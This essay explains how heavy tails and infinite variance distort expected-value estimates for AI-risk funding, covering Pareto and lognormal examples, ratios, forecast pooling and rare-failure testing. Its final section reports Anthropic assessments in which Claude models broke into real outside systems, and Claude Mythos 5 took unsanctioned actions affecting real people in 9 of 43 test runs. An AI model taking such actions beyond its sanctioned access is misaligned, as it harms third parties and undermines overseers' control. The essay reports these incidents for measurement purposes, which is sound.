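# Heavy tails and infinite variance in expected value estimates for AI risk interventions

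## What heavy tails do to an average

People who fund or design work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) commonly estimate how much good a project does by calculating its expected value. They multiply the amount by which the project lowers the probability of a catastrophe, such as humans losing control of a powerful AI system, by the loss the catastrophe would cause. Both numbers are uncertain. The change in probability may be a tiny fraction of a percentage point, and the loss could range from thousands of deaths to human extinction, so estimators average the result over many possible values of both.

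When a few extreme cases make up most of an average, the average may settle only after an enormous number of simulated cases. It may also depend on the largest loss the modeler chose to allow, and in some models it does not exist. These problems come from a property of probability distributions called a heavy tail, which statisticians have studied mostly in finance, insurance and physics.

### Means, variances and two theorems

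The expected value, or mean, of an uncertain quantity is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1,000, and nothing otherwise, has a mean of $10, although no ticket pays $10. The variance measures spread. It is the average squared distance of the outcomes from the mean, weighted by the same probabilities. Its square root is the standard deviation, which is about $99.50 for the ticket. Because the distances are squared, an outcome a hundred times farther from the mean adds ten thousand times as much to the variance as an equally likely nearer one, so extreme outcomes affect the variance far more than they affect the mean.

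When a model has too many outcomes to list, the estimator can use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws input values at random, computes the result for each draw and averages the results. Two theorems justify this method. The first is the law of large numbers, under which the average of independent draws approaches the mean as the number of draws grows. The mean must exist for this to hold, but *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) points out that the variance need not be finite.

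The central limit theorem requires a finite variance. When the number of draws n is large, the gap between their average and the true mean roughly follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), with a standard deviation equal to that of a single draw divided by √n. The average of 10,000 lottery tickets typically misses the true mean of $10 by about $1, and halving that error takes four times as many tickets. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, note that the √n formula is exact at every n, while the bell shape appears only in the limit.

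### The tail index

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which that probability is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and α is the tail index. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, however large x is. With α = 1.2, a value twice as extreme is only 2.3 times as rare. Under a normal distribution, a value eight standard deviations above the mean is about fifty billion times as rare as one four standard deviations above it. Many real quantities follow such a power law only far from the centre, in which case α describes only the tail. Some statisticians report the reciprocal, 1/α, which is called the tail shape and written k.

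The tail index determines which averages exist. To compute the mean, one adds up each value times its probability. Far out in the tail the values grow while the probabilities shrink, and the sum stays finite only if α is above 1. The variance involves the squares of the values, which grow faster, so it is finite only if α is above 2. This leaves three regimes:

- With α above 2, the mean and the variance are both finite, and the central limit theorem applies.
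- With α above 1 and up to 2, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. The average still converges, at a slower rate.
- With α of 1 or less, there is no finite mean for the average to converge to.

*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives a formula for the share of a Pareto distribution's mean that comes from the largest outcomes. The top fraction q of outcomes supplies q^(1−1/α) of the mean. At α = 1.2 the exponent is one sixth, so the top 1% of outcomes supplies 46% of the mean and the top millionth supplies 10%.

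| Tail index α | Variance | Share of the mean from the top 1% | Increase in draws that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | finite | 5% | 4 times |
| 1.75 | infinite | 14% | 5 times |
| 1.5 | infinite | 22% | 8 times |
| 1.2 | infinite | 46% | 64 times |
| 1.1 | infinite | 66% | 2,048 times |

### Slow convergence

The last column of the table follows from how fast the error shrinks. When the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, the typical error of an average of n draws falls in proportion to n^−(1−1/α), instead of the usual n^−1/2. At α = 1.2 the error falls with the sixth root of n, so halving it takes 2^6 = 64 times as many draws. Cutting it to a tenth takes a million times as many, compared with a hundred times when the variance is finite.

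Suppose someone simulates a million draws from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2. The top millionth of outcomes contributes a tenth of the mean, and there is a 37% chance that no draw lands there. In those runs the average comes out about 10% too low, and nothing in the sample reveals the gap. In other runs one huge draw pushes the average well above the mean. Taleb explains that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, when a sum is very large it is almost always because a single term is very large. Most runs therefore underestimate the mean. In this example, 88% of individual draws fall below the mean, which is six times the smallest possible value.

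When the variance is infinite, the central limit theorem no longer applies. Sums of draws instead approach a stable distribution that keeps the heavy tail of the original, so the usual margin of error, two standard deviations divided by √n, has no basis. Software will still report this margin because any finite sample has a finite variance, and an analyst needs separate tests to check whether it is meaningful.

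Lugosi and Mendelson set out a result that no method of estimating the mean from the draws alone can beat the slow rate in the worst case. One such method splits the draws into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. It protects much better against a freak result than a plain average does, but it converges no faster. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) gives the same rate and notes that a truncated average, which ignores draws beyond a threshold, attains it. The restriction to "the draws alone" matters because someone running a simulation also knows the distribution that produced the draws. Importance sampling uses that knowledge by drawing extreme cases more often than they occur and then weighting them down.

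### The 10^14 figure

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published single predicted death tolls, and critics attacked the predictions when they failed. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argued that both sides were wrong, because a single number gives almost no information about a quantity whose average depends on rare extremes. They cite an estimate by two of them that puts the tail index (α) of pandemic deaths below 1. As a cautious rule of thumb, they would treat any variable with α of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice. They report that the average of a Pareto "80/20" variable, in which a fifth of the cases supply four fifths of the total, needs about 10^14 observations to become as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution.

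*Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) shows that an exact 80/20 split requires α of about 1.16. Taleb and his co-authors use 1.13. The count varies between Taleb's works. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) gives more than 10^9 from an approximate formula. The text of his 2020 book gives 10^11, and a table in the same book gives 1.86 × 10^14 for α = 9/8.

The table's figure is in the hundreds of trillions because the error shrinks slowly and starts out larger. At α = 9/8 the error falls with the ninth root of n, so it takes about 4.4 million draws to shrink it by as much as 30 normal draws do. The table also compares stable distributions with equal scale parameters, and at equal scale a single draw from the one-sided heavy-tailed distribution lies, on average, about seven times as far from its mean as a normal draw does. Making up that factor of seven at a ninth-root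 rate takes 7^9, or about 40 million, times as many draws. If the average deviations were equal for a single draw, millions of observations would be enough, but no record of pandemics or wars is that long.

Taleb and his co-authors argue that the tail index, α, is much easier to estimate than the mean, and that a policy-maker should act on the shape of the tail. For a pure Pareto distribution with smallest value m, one can compute the mean from the index as m × α/(α − 1), without averaging the data. But when α is close to 1, a small error in α changes the result a lot. The mean is 11 times the smallest value at α = 1.1 and 4.3 times at α = 1.3, and estimates of α from real data are often too imprecise to tell these two values apart.

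### When the mean is infinite

Simple calculations can produce infinite means. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give the example of dividing 1 by a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The result exceeds x with probability 1/x, so its tail index is exactly 1 and its mean is infinite. Any spreadsheet that divides by an uncertain quantity with a real chance of being near zero has the same problem.

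Any actual sample still has a finite average, but that average keeps growing as the sample does. With α = 0.7, ten times as many draws typically give an average 2.7 times as high. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that, for independent Pareto variables with α of 1 or less, a weighted average of several draws is stochastically larger than a single draw, meaning that it is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) extends this work and describes diversification in such cases as a source of risk. An insurer that spread its money over many risks of this kind would be more likely to suffer a large loss than one that held a single risk of the same total size.

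### Why an upper limit may not help

One objection to infinite variance is that real quantities have upper limits. A pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive, and an insurer cannot owe more than the sum of its policies. The objection is mathematically correct. If a quantity lies between zero and an upper limit B, its variance cannot exceed B²/4, so the variance is finite and the central limit theorem applies once the sample is large enough.

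But a finite variance can still be so large that an average needs an impractical number of draws. If the earlier Pareto distribution with α = 1.2 is capped at a million times its smallest value, with every larger value counted as the cap, the average needs about 490,000 draws for a relative error of 10% (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the quantity estimated). Raising the cap to a billion times the smallest value increases the mean by only 4%, but increases the number of draws needed to about 110 million. With α below 1, the mean keeps growing as the cap rises, so the estimate depends on the cap the modeller chose. Chen and Wang write that infinite-mean models often fit the observed data better than the alternatives, and that the usual corrections, capping the values or thinning the tail, "may give varying or even misleading results".

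The lognormal distribution has the same difficulty without any cap. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, which happens when many independent uncertain factors are multiplied. Its mean and variance are always finite. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, and the standard deviation is √(e^(σ²) − 1) times the mean. Both ratios grow very fast with σ. Estimating the mean with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 170 draws at σ = 1, 5,400 at σ = 2, 810,000 at σ = 3 and 890 million at σ = 4.

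A σ of 4 is easy to reach. Multiplying four independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of a thousand, gives a σ slightly above 4. At a σ of 4, the top of the 90% range is about half a million times the bottom, and half of the mean comes from the top 1 in 32,000 outcomes. A simulation with 10,000 draws misses all of these outcomes 73% of the time, and when it does, its estimate is typically less than half of the true mean. *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, by Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, describes this effect in electric currents through very thin insulating layers, where the law of large numbers fails for finite but "surprisingly large" samples. Taleb finds that the lognormal behaves much like a normal distribution at low σ and like a power law with a tail index of about 1 at high σ. For someone with a fixed computing budget, a very wide lognormal and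 an infinite-variance Pareto may differ little in practice.

### Outcomes, beliefs and simulation error

The word "uncertainty" covers three different things in these estimates, and people often confuse them.

Outcomes in the world can have heavy tails. Most earthquakes do little damage and a few destroy cities, and knowing the exact distribution would not change that. Chen and Wang collect estimates of the tail index from many fields: 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses, 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from nuclear power accidents and cyber incidents, and below 1 for deaths in pandemics. On those figures, losses from several kinds of disaster have no finite mean, at least over the range the data cover.

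The beliefs of the person making the estimate can also have heavy tails, even about a quantity that has one fixed value. Nobody knows how many people will live after this century, and a reasonable person might spread their belief over many orders of magnitude. A belief with a heavy tail can follow from one without. Taleb and colleagues consider a quantity that grows exponentially at an uncertain rate r, such as the number of infections in an epidemic. If r follows an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail, the probability that r exceeds y is e^(−λy). After one unit of time the quantity has grown by a factor of e^r, and the probability that this factor exceeds x is x^(−λ), which is a Pareto distribution with tail index λ. In their illustration λ is 1/2, so the belief about the outcome has no finite mean, even though the belief about the growth rate has no heavy tail.

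Monte Carlo error is the part of an estimate's error that more random draws would remove. An estimator who uses the Pareto formula for the mean makes no draws and has no Monte Carlo error, but if they cannot tell whether α is 1.1 or 1.3, the answer is still uncertain by a factor of 2.5. Similarly, a narrow margin of error from a long simulation is no evidence that the inputs are right. Even when the inputs are perfectly known, a model can give a different answer on every run if it uses too few draws.

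An estimate for an intervention against AI catastrophe can combine heavy-tailed harms, very uncertain inputs and a tiny chance of making a difference. Consider a grant for research into detecting deception by AI systems. The harm from a failure in such a system might stop at one company or spread across the world, and if it resembled the losses from cyber incidents, its tail would be very heavy. There is no record of AI catastrophes to check this against. The estimator must also rely on judgement for the probability of a catastrophe, the share of that probability the research would remove and the value of what would be lost. Each of these estimates may be uncertain by orders of magnitude, and their product may be close to a wide lognormal. If the grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, a simulation that plays out each possible future will find a prevented catastrophe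 in about one draw per million, even when every input is known exactly. The program treats random draws for a disaster's severity the same way as random draws for the estimator's own ignorance, so the estimator has to keep track of the two kinds before the program averages the results.

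## Writing out the estimate and finding its heavy-tailed parts

An estimate of what an intervention achieves for its money has three inputs:

benefit per dollar = (change in the probability of catastrophe × value at stake) ÷ cost

The change in probability is the chance of a catastrophe without the intervention minus the chance with it. The value at stake is whatever the catastrophe would destroy, which analysts often count in lives. Dividing the cost by the benefit gives a cost per life saved.

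A heavy tail can come from one of these inputs or from the arithmetic that combines them. It helps to look for the source before running any simulation, because the average doesn't show where its largest cases came from.

### The example programme

The numbers in this example are invented. A research programme costs $10 million and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding whether an AI catastrophe happens. In three quarters of those cases it prevents the catastrophe. In the other quarter it backfires and causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. The programme therefore reduces the probability of catastrophe by a net 1 in 200,000.

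The value at stake is lognormal, with a median of 1 billion lives, and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 3. The count includes future people, who would never be born if the catastrophe happened. On these assumptions, there is a 5% chance that fewer than about 7 million lives are at stake and a 5% chance that more than about 139 billion are.

The mean of this lognormal is e^4.5, or about 90, times its median, so the mean value at stake is 90 billion lives. Dividing by 200,000 gives 450,000 lives saved on average, at about $22 each. Using the median instead would give 5,000 lives at $2,000 each. Both results come from the same beliefs, but only the one based on the mean is an expected value.

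Half of the mean value at stake comes from the top 0.135% of cases, those with more than 8 trillion lives at stake. Leaving those cases out would double the cost per life to $44. Yet few people have a firm opinion on whether the chance of such a case is 0.135% or a tenth of that.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

Estimators usually calculate the value at stake from other quantities. For example, they might multiply the number of people alive in a typical century by the number of centuries humanity would last without the catastrophe and by the share of those lives the catastrophe would remove. Suppose that each factor is lognormal, with a 90% chance that its true value lies between a tenth of its median and ten times its median.

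The logarithm of each factor then has a standard deviation of 1.40. When independent factors are multiplied, the variances of their logarithms add, so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 1.40 × √3, or 2.42. The 90% range of the product runs from 1/54 to 54 times its median. Multiplying the three extremes would give a much wider range, from 1/1,000 to 1,000 times the median, but all three factors are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction.

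The mean is nevertheless about 19 times the median. Each factor has a mean 2.66 times its median, and the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so the ratio is 2.66³. A fourth factor of the same kind would raise the ratio to about 50. Multiplying the three medians therefore underestimates the expected value by a factor of about 19.

Dependence between the factors can matter even more. If the logarithms of the three factors have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the mean rises from 19 times the median to about 360 times. Dependence can also lower an estimate. The calculation for the example programme assumes that the chance of making a difference is the same however much is at stake. If the programme could affect only catastrophes with less than 8 trillion lives at stake, its expected benefit would halve.

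Breiman's lemma gives the tail of the product when one factor has a power-law tail. If X has tail index α and Y is an independent positive factor with a lighter tail, then XY also has tail index α. (The exact condition is that Y^(α+ε) has a finite mean for some ε > 0.) *The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix* (2016) includes the related case of two independent factors with the same tail index, whose product also has that index. *Foundations of regular variation on topological spaces* (2025) extends the lemma to a lighter factor that is a vector or a function, so a list of losses by country has the same tail index as a severity factor that the countries share.

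The product's tail is therefore as heavy as that of its heaviest-tailed factor, and research on the other factors cannot change this. Suppose the value at stake has α = 1.2 and an estimator multiplies it by one of the tenfold-uncertain lognormal factors above. Far out in the tail, the product is about four times as likely to exceed a given threshold as it would be if that factor were known to equal its median. Learning the factor exactly would remove this fourfold increase, but α would still be 1.2 and the variance would still be infinite.

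The lemma describes only the far tail, which may lie beyond the values that matter in practice. Multiplying the example programme's lognormal value at stake by a Pareto factor with α = 3 gives a product with α = 3 and finite variance. But the lognormal is so wide that it accounts for most of the spread in any simulation of ordinary size, and the average is no easier to compute than it was without the Pareto factor.

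### Dividing by something close to zero

If an uncertain quantity Y has a positive probability density at zero, dividing a fixed amount by Y gives a tail index of 1, as in Chen and Wang's example. For 1/Y to exceed a large number x, Y must lie between 0 and 1/x, which has a probability of roughly the density at zero divided by x.

A cost per life has this problem whenever the number of lives saved could be close to zero. Suppose an estimator expects a $10 million project to save about 5,000 lives, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2,500. The project then has a 1 in 4,600 chance of saving between zero and ten lives, which puts the cost above $1 million per life, and a 1 in 46,000 chance of costing more than $10 million per life. Each further tenfold range of costs is ten times less likely but ten times more expensive, so each adds about $500 to the average, and the total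 grows without limit. If the project does slight harm, the ratio takes huge negative values. The mean cost per life therefore does not exist, even though nothing about the project itself is extreme.

Health economists face the same problem when they compare treatments. *Protocol for the PINCER trial*, the plan for a trial of a pharmacist-led scheme to reduce clinical errors, notes that a ratio of two distributions need not have a finite mean or variance. The investigators instead planned to resample their data at least 1,000 times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ratio, which exist even when its mean does not.

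Another remedy is to avoid division by calculating the net benefit, which *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* recommends. The net benefit is the effect multiplied by what the decision maker would pay for one unit of it, minus the cost. A funder willing to pay $1,000 per life would value the example programme at $450 million minus $10 million, or $440 million. With the median value at stake, the programme would lose $5 million. Using net benefit removes the tail that division creates, but a heavy tail in the value at stake remains.

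Even when every average is finite, the mean of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the means. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives an example built in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool for uncertain quantities, in which the mean cost per life was $3,400, or 34 times the useful figure. In a simpler example from the same post, a project has a 4.8% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 95.2% chance of saving one. If the project costs $1,000, dividing that by the mean of 49 lives saved gives about $20 per life. The mean of the cost per life is $952, because in 95.2% of cases the project saves only one life, at a cost of $1,000.

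The relevant price for a funder who pays for a hundred such projects is $20 per life, because they will spend $100,000 and save about 4,900 lives. The $952 figure would matter only to someone who had promised to save exactly one life at whatever price the project turned out to offer, and few funders make such promises.

The mean of a ratio is the right figure when the budget is fixed and the price is uncertain. Suppose a funder will spend $1 million on safety tests of AI systems, and the price per test will be either $10 or $190, with equal probability. The funder will buy either 100,000 tests or about 5,300, for an average of nearly 53,000. Dividing the budget by the mean price of $100 would give only 10,000.

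If the cost depends on how a project turns out, averaging its effect per dollar can give an estimate with the wrong sign. Consider a project that is equally likely to spend $1 million and save 100 lives, or to spend $100 million and cause 200 deaths. Per million dollars, it saves 100 lives in the first case and causes 2 deaths in the second, which averages to 49 lives saved, but its expected effect is a loss of 50 lives. A funder who must accept whichever case occurs should compare the mean effect with the mean cost.

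The example programme has a fixed cost, so its mean benefit per dollar equals its mean benefit divided by that cost. Its mean cost per life is undefined, because the programme changes nothing in 99,999 cases out of 100,000, and in each of those the calculation would divide $10 million by zero. The $22 per life is the cost divided by the mean number of lives saved.

### Growth over long periods

Estimates that count future people often assume that population or wealth will grow for centuries. A small uncertainty about the growth rate then becomes a very large uncertainty about the total.

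If the annual growth rate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and stays the same for the whole period, the standard deviation of the logarithm of total growth rises by 0.01 each year. After 300 years it reaches 3, as in the example programme, and the mean of total growth is 90 times the median. After 600 years it reaches 6, and the mean is 66 million times the median.

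These figures depend on the growth rate staying the same every year. If the rate varied independently from year to year with the same spread, good and bad years would largely cancel, and after 300 years the mean would be only about 1.5% above the median. The wide tail comes from not knowing the long-run rate, since yearly fluctuations around a known rate add little.

With an exponentially distributed growth rate, as in the epidemic example, the total has a power-law tail whose index falls over time. If the mean rate is 1% a year, the index after T years is 100/T. The total therefore has infinite variance from year 50 and no finite mean from year 100. Extending a spreadsheet's horizon from 40 years to 120 would take the estimate from a finite mean to an infinite one, even with the same beliefs about growth.

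Slower forms of growth can also produce wide tails. If humanity spread through space at an uncertain speed, the volume it reached would be proportional to the cube of that speed. Cubing a quantity triples the standard deviation of its logarithm and divides its tail index by three. The speed of light limits how fast humanity could spread, but the range of possible speeds below it is very wide. A model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities uses this kind of cubic population growth over tens of thousands of years.

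### Not knowing the spread

The calculations so far treat the width of each distribution as known. In practice, whoever makes the estimate has to guess the width or infer it from a few past cases, and this uncertainty makes the tail heavier.

Suppose someone has seen n values from a normal distribution and knows neither its mean nor its variance. Under the standard assumptions, their prediction for the next value follows a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail with index n − 1. With three values, the prediction has infinite variance, and with two it has no mean. With five values, the chance of the next one landing more than five units of scale above the centre is about 1 in 270. For a normal distribution with a known variance, the chance of landing more than five standard deviations above the mean is 1 in 3.5 million.

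The tail is heavier because the few values seen so far may have been unusually close together, with the true spread much larger. A Student t variable is a normal variable multiplied by a random scale with a power-law tail. *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) uses this as an example of Breiman's lemma, since the normal factor has a lighter tail and the product inherits the tail of the scale.

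The problem is worse for a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed. If the estimator infers the spread of the logarithm from data, the prediction for the logarithm has a power-law tail. Converting the prediction back to lives makes the tail heavier than any power law, so the mean is infinite no matter how many past values there are. The economist Martin Weitzman used this result in a theorem about catastrophic climate change.

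The example programme avoids this because its log standard deviation is fixed at 3. That number is a guess, however, and the answer is very sensitive to it:

| Log standard deviation | Mean value at stake (lives) | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 billion | $271 |
| 2.5 | 23 billion | $88 |
| 3 | 90 billion | $22 |
| 3.5 | 457 billion | $4.40 |
| 4 | 3 trillion | $0.67 |

The median is 1 billion lives in every row. Giving equal weight to spreads of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 would produce a mean of 190 billion lives, four fifths of which comes from the 3.5 case. The cost per life would fall to about $10.50, so being less sure of the spread makes the programme look twice as good.

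### The probability factor

The change in probability cannot exceed 1, so by Breiman's lemma the product's tail index cannot be lower than that of the value at stake. Uncertainty about the change can still span many orders of magnitude, most of them at very small values.

An estimator often starts from the overall probability of catastrophe, but there is little direct evidence about it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but that analysts can handle the uncertainty without asking experts for a probability. Many analysts who do ask for one break it into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Froolow (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applied this method to a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which six steps must all occur for catastrophe to follow. The steps include developers finding it harder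 to build a safe system than an unsafe one that is still attractive to deploy, and the system gaining enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts, and asked for the probability of each of six steps given the earlier ones. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. Froolow then simulated 5,000 forecasts by taking each step's probability from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the six probabilities. The risk was below 3% in about half of the forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

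Froolow attributes the cluster of low results to the fact that no probability can exceed 100%. If one step has a probability of 10%, the product cannot exceed 10%, however likely the other steps are.

The headline figure was 1.6%. It is the geometric mean of the odds, which one obtains by turning each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying the n odds together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%. The difference mattered because Froolow had entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic funder that put the risk at 15% and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its direction.

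The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes largely from the choice of average. Both figures use geometric means of odds, but the 18.7% comes from averaging each step before multiplying, and the 1.6% from averaging after. The order changes the result for this kind of average, though not for the arithmetic mean of independent draws. Multiplying the six arithmetic means gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's 9.65%, and missing survey answers account for the small gap. Uncertainty about the steps therefore made the distribution very lopsided without lowering the expected probability.

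Mixing answers from different people can also lower the average estimate. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing each step's answer at random from either forecaster gives an average of only 2.6%, because most of the synthetic forecasts contain several low answers. In Froolow's survey, keeping each person's six answers together raises the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Froolow lists this as a main weakness of the method, which he calls "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

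Dependence also matters in models of layered protection. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines one such model of AI catastrophe. He argues that, for someone with no reason to favour one probability over another, the relations between the layers make disaster more likely than it first appears.

### Pooling forecasts and placing bets

Commenters on Froolow's essay disagreed about which average to use. Part of the disagreement came from confusing the task of combining several people's forecasts into one with the task of acting on one's own uncertainty.

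The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is the correct one to use for decisions. Suppose a coin toss selects one of two urns, one with 1% red balls and the other with 19%, and someone draws a ball from that urn. Over many repetitions, 10% of the balls drawn will be red, so a $1 ticket that pays $15 for a red ball is worth $1.50 on average. Someone who used the geometric mean of the odds would get a probability of 4.6%, value the ticket at 70 cents and refuse a good bet. Expected value is proportional to the probability of the outcome, so someone unsure between two levels of risk should also use their arithmetic mean.

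Combining other people's forecasts is harder, because each forecast is evidence whose weight depends on what the forecaster knows. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which an event has a prior probability of 50%, and two experts with independent evidence each forecast 25%. Someone who combines their evidence should arrive at 10%, whereas averaging either the probabilities or the log odds gives 25%.

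The same post defends the arithmetic mean as the better rule of thumb. It describes three experts judging three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives 32.5% for each event, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling brings the total to 100%, but the probability of an event then depends on which other events the experts were asked about. The post also points out that log odds are unbounded, so one careless forecaster can move the result arbitrarily far by giving an extreme probability.

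Replies to the post offered evidence against averaging probabilities. On the forecasting site Metaculus, averaging log odds or taking the median beat averaging probabilities. One commenter simulated experts who see the same stream of information but stop watching at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give more extreme forecasts, and averaging log odds did better because it gave these forecasts more weight. Another commenter imagined ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. If nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10, the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain.

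An estimator can pool forecasts with the geometric mean and still need the arithmetic mean afterwards. The Metaculus results concern real people who each gave an overall forecast. Froolow's synthetic forecasts combine answers from different people, and the essay also treats them as possible worlds, each with some probability of being the one we live in. If they are possible worlds, the expected risk is their arithmetic mean, 9.65%. The distribution is still useful, as Froolow argues, because low-risk and high-risk worlds may call for different strategies, and a funder could gain a lot by finding out which one it is in.

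For the example programme, suppose the estimator thinks its chance of deciding the outcome is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. The geometric mean is 1 in 100,000, which gives the earlier cost of $22 per life. The arithmetic mean is 3.7 in 100,000, which lowers the expected cost per life to $6. Nine tenths of that average comes from the 1 in 10,000 case, so it is worth checking whether the programme could have so large an effect.

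## Measuring how much an intervention lowers a small probability

The change in probability has the least evidence behind it of the three inputs, but researchers can test part of it by experiment. They can run an AI system many times with a safeguard and many times without it, and count the failures. This works well when failures are common. Rarer failures take more runs to measure, and developers hope the failures that matter most in these estimates will never happen.

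### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others, and a tester sees no failures in n trials. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. After a million trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure probability is below about three in a million.

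Calculating an expected value requires an average over the possible failure rates, which trials without a failure can't determine on their own. If a funder starts out treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the average after a million trials without a failure is one in a million. If they instead start out treating every order of magnitude from one in a trillion up to 1 as equally likely, the average after the same trials is about one in 13 million.

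Showing that an intervention works takes more trials. Suppose the failure rate is p without the intervention and p/2 with it, and each group has n trials. The expected numbers of failures are np and np/2, so the expected difference is np/2. The variance of a count of rare events roughly equals its mean, so the standard error of the difference is about √(1.5np). The expected difference equals two standard errors when np/2 = 2√(1.5np), which gives n = 24/p. If p is one in a million, each group needs 24 million trials, which would produce about 24 failures without the intervention and 12 with it.

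Even then, the observed difference will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Raising the chance of reaching that threshold to 80% takes about 48/p trials per group. Detecting a smaller effect takes far more trials. For a 10% reduction, even a 50% chance of reaching the threshold takes 760/p per group.

| Failure rate p | Clean trials that put the upper bound at p | Trials in each group to show a halving |
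|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 240,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 24 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 24 billion |

Large AI developers have records on this scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about. That is a rate of one in 120 million, with a 95% range from about one in 440 million to one in 47 million. Showing that a fix had halved this rate would take 2.9 billion transcripts with the fix and another 2.9 billion without it.

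But the rate depends heavily on which transcripts one counts. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet. An earlier scan covered only the about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during such a test. It found three of the incidents, or one in 47,000.

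The rate was far higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately enabled internet access. The model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, about a hundred runs in each group would be enough to show that an intervention had halved it. A failure rate applies only to a particular system in particular situations, so anyone estimating an intervention's effect has to say which situations it would change.

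### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A trial without a failure can still show how close the system came to one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method based on this idea. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal on most tries and dangerous instructions on a few. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the query. For a specific answer, the tester can also calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. This makes it possible to measure a chance of one in a billion without seeing the behaviour.

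The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many values. It has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a test set, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and note, for each, the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score.
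4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

On this scale, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast value is then 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of 0.2%, and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of 1.7%. An ordinary test that sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

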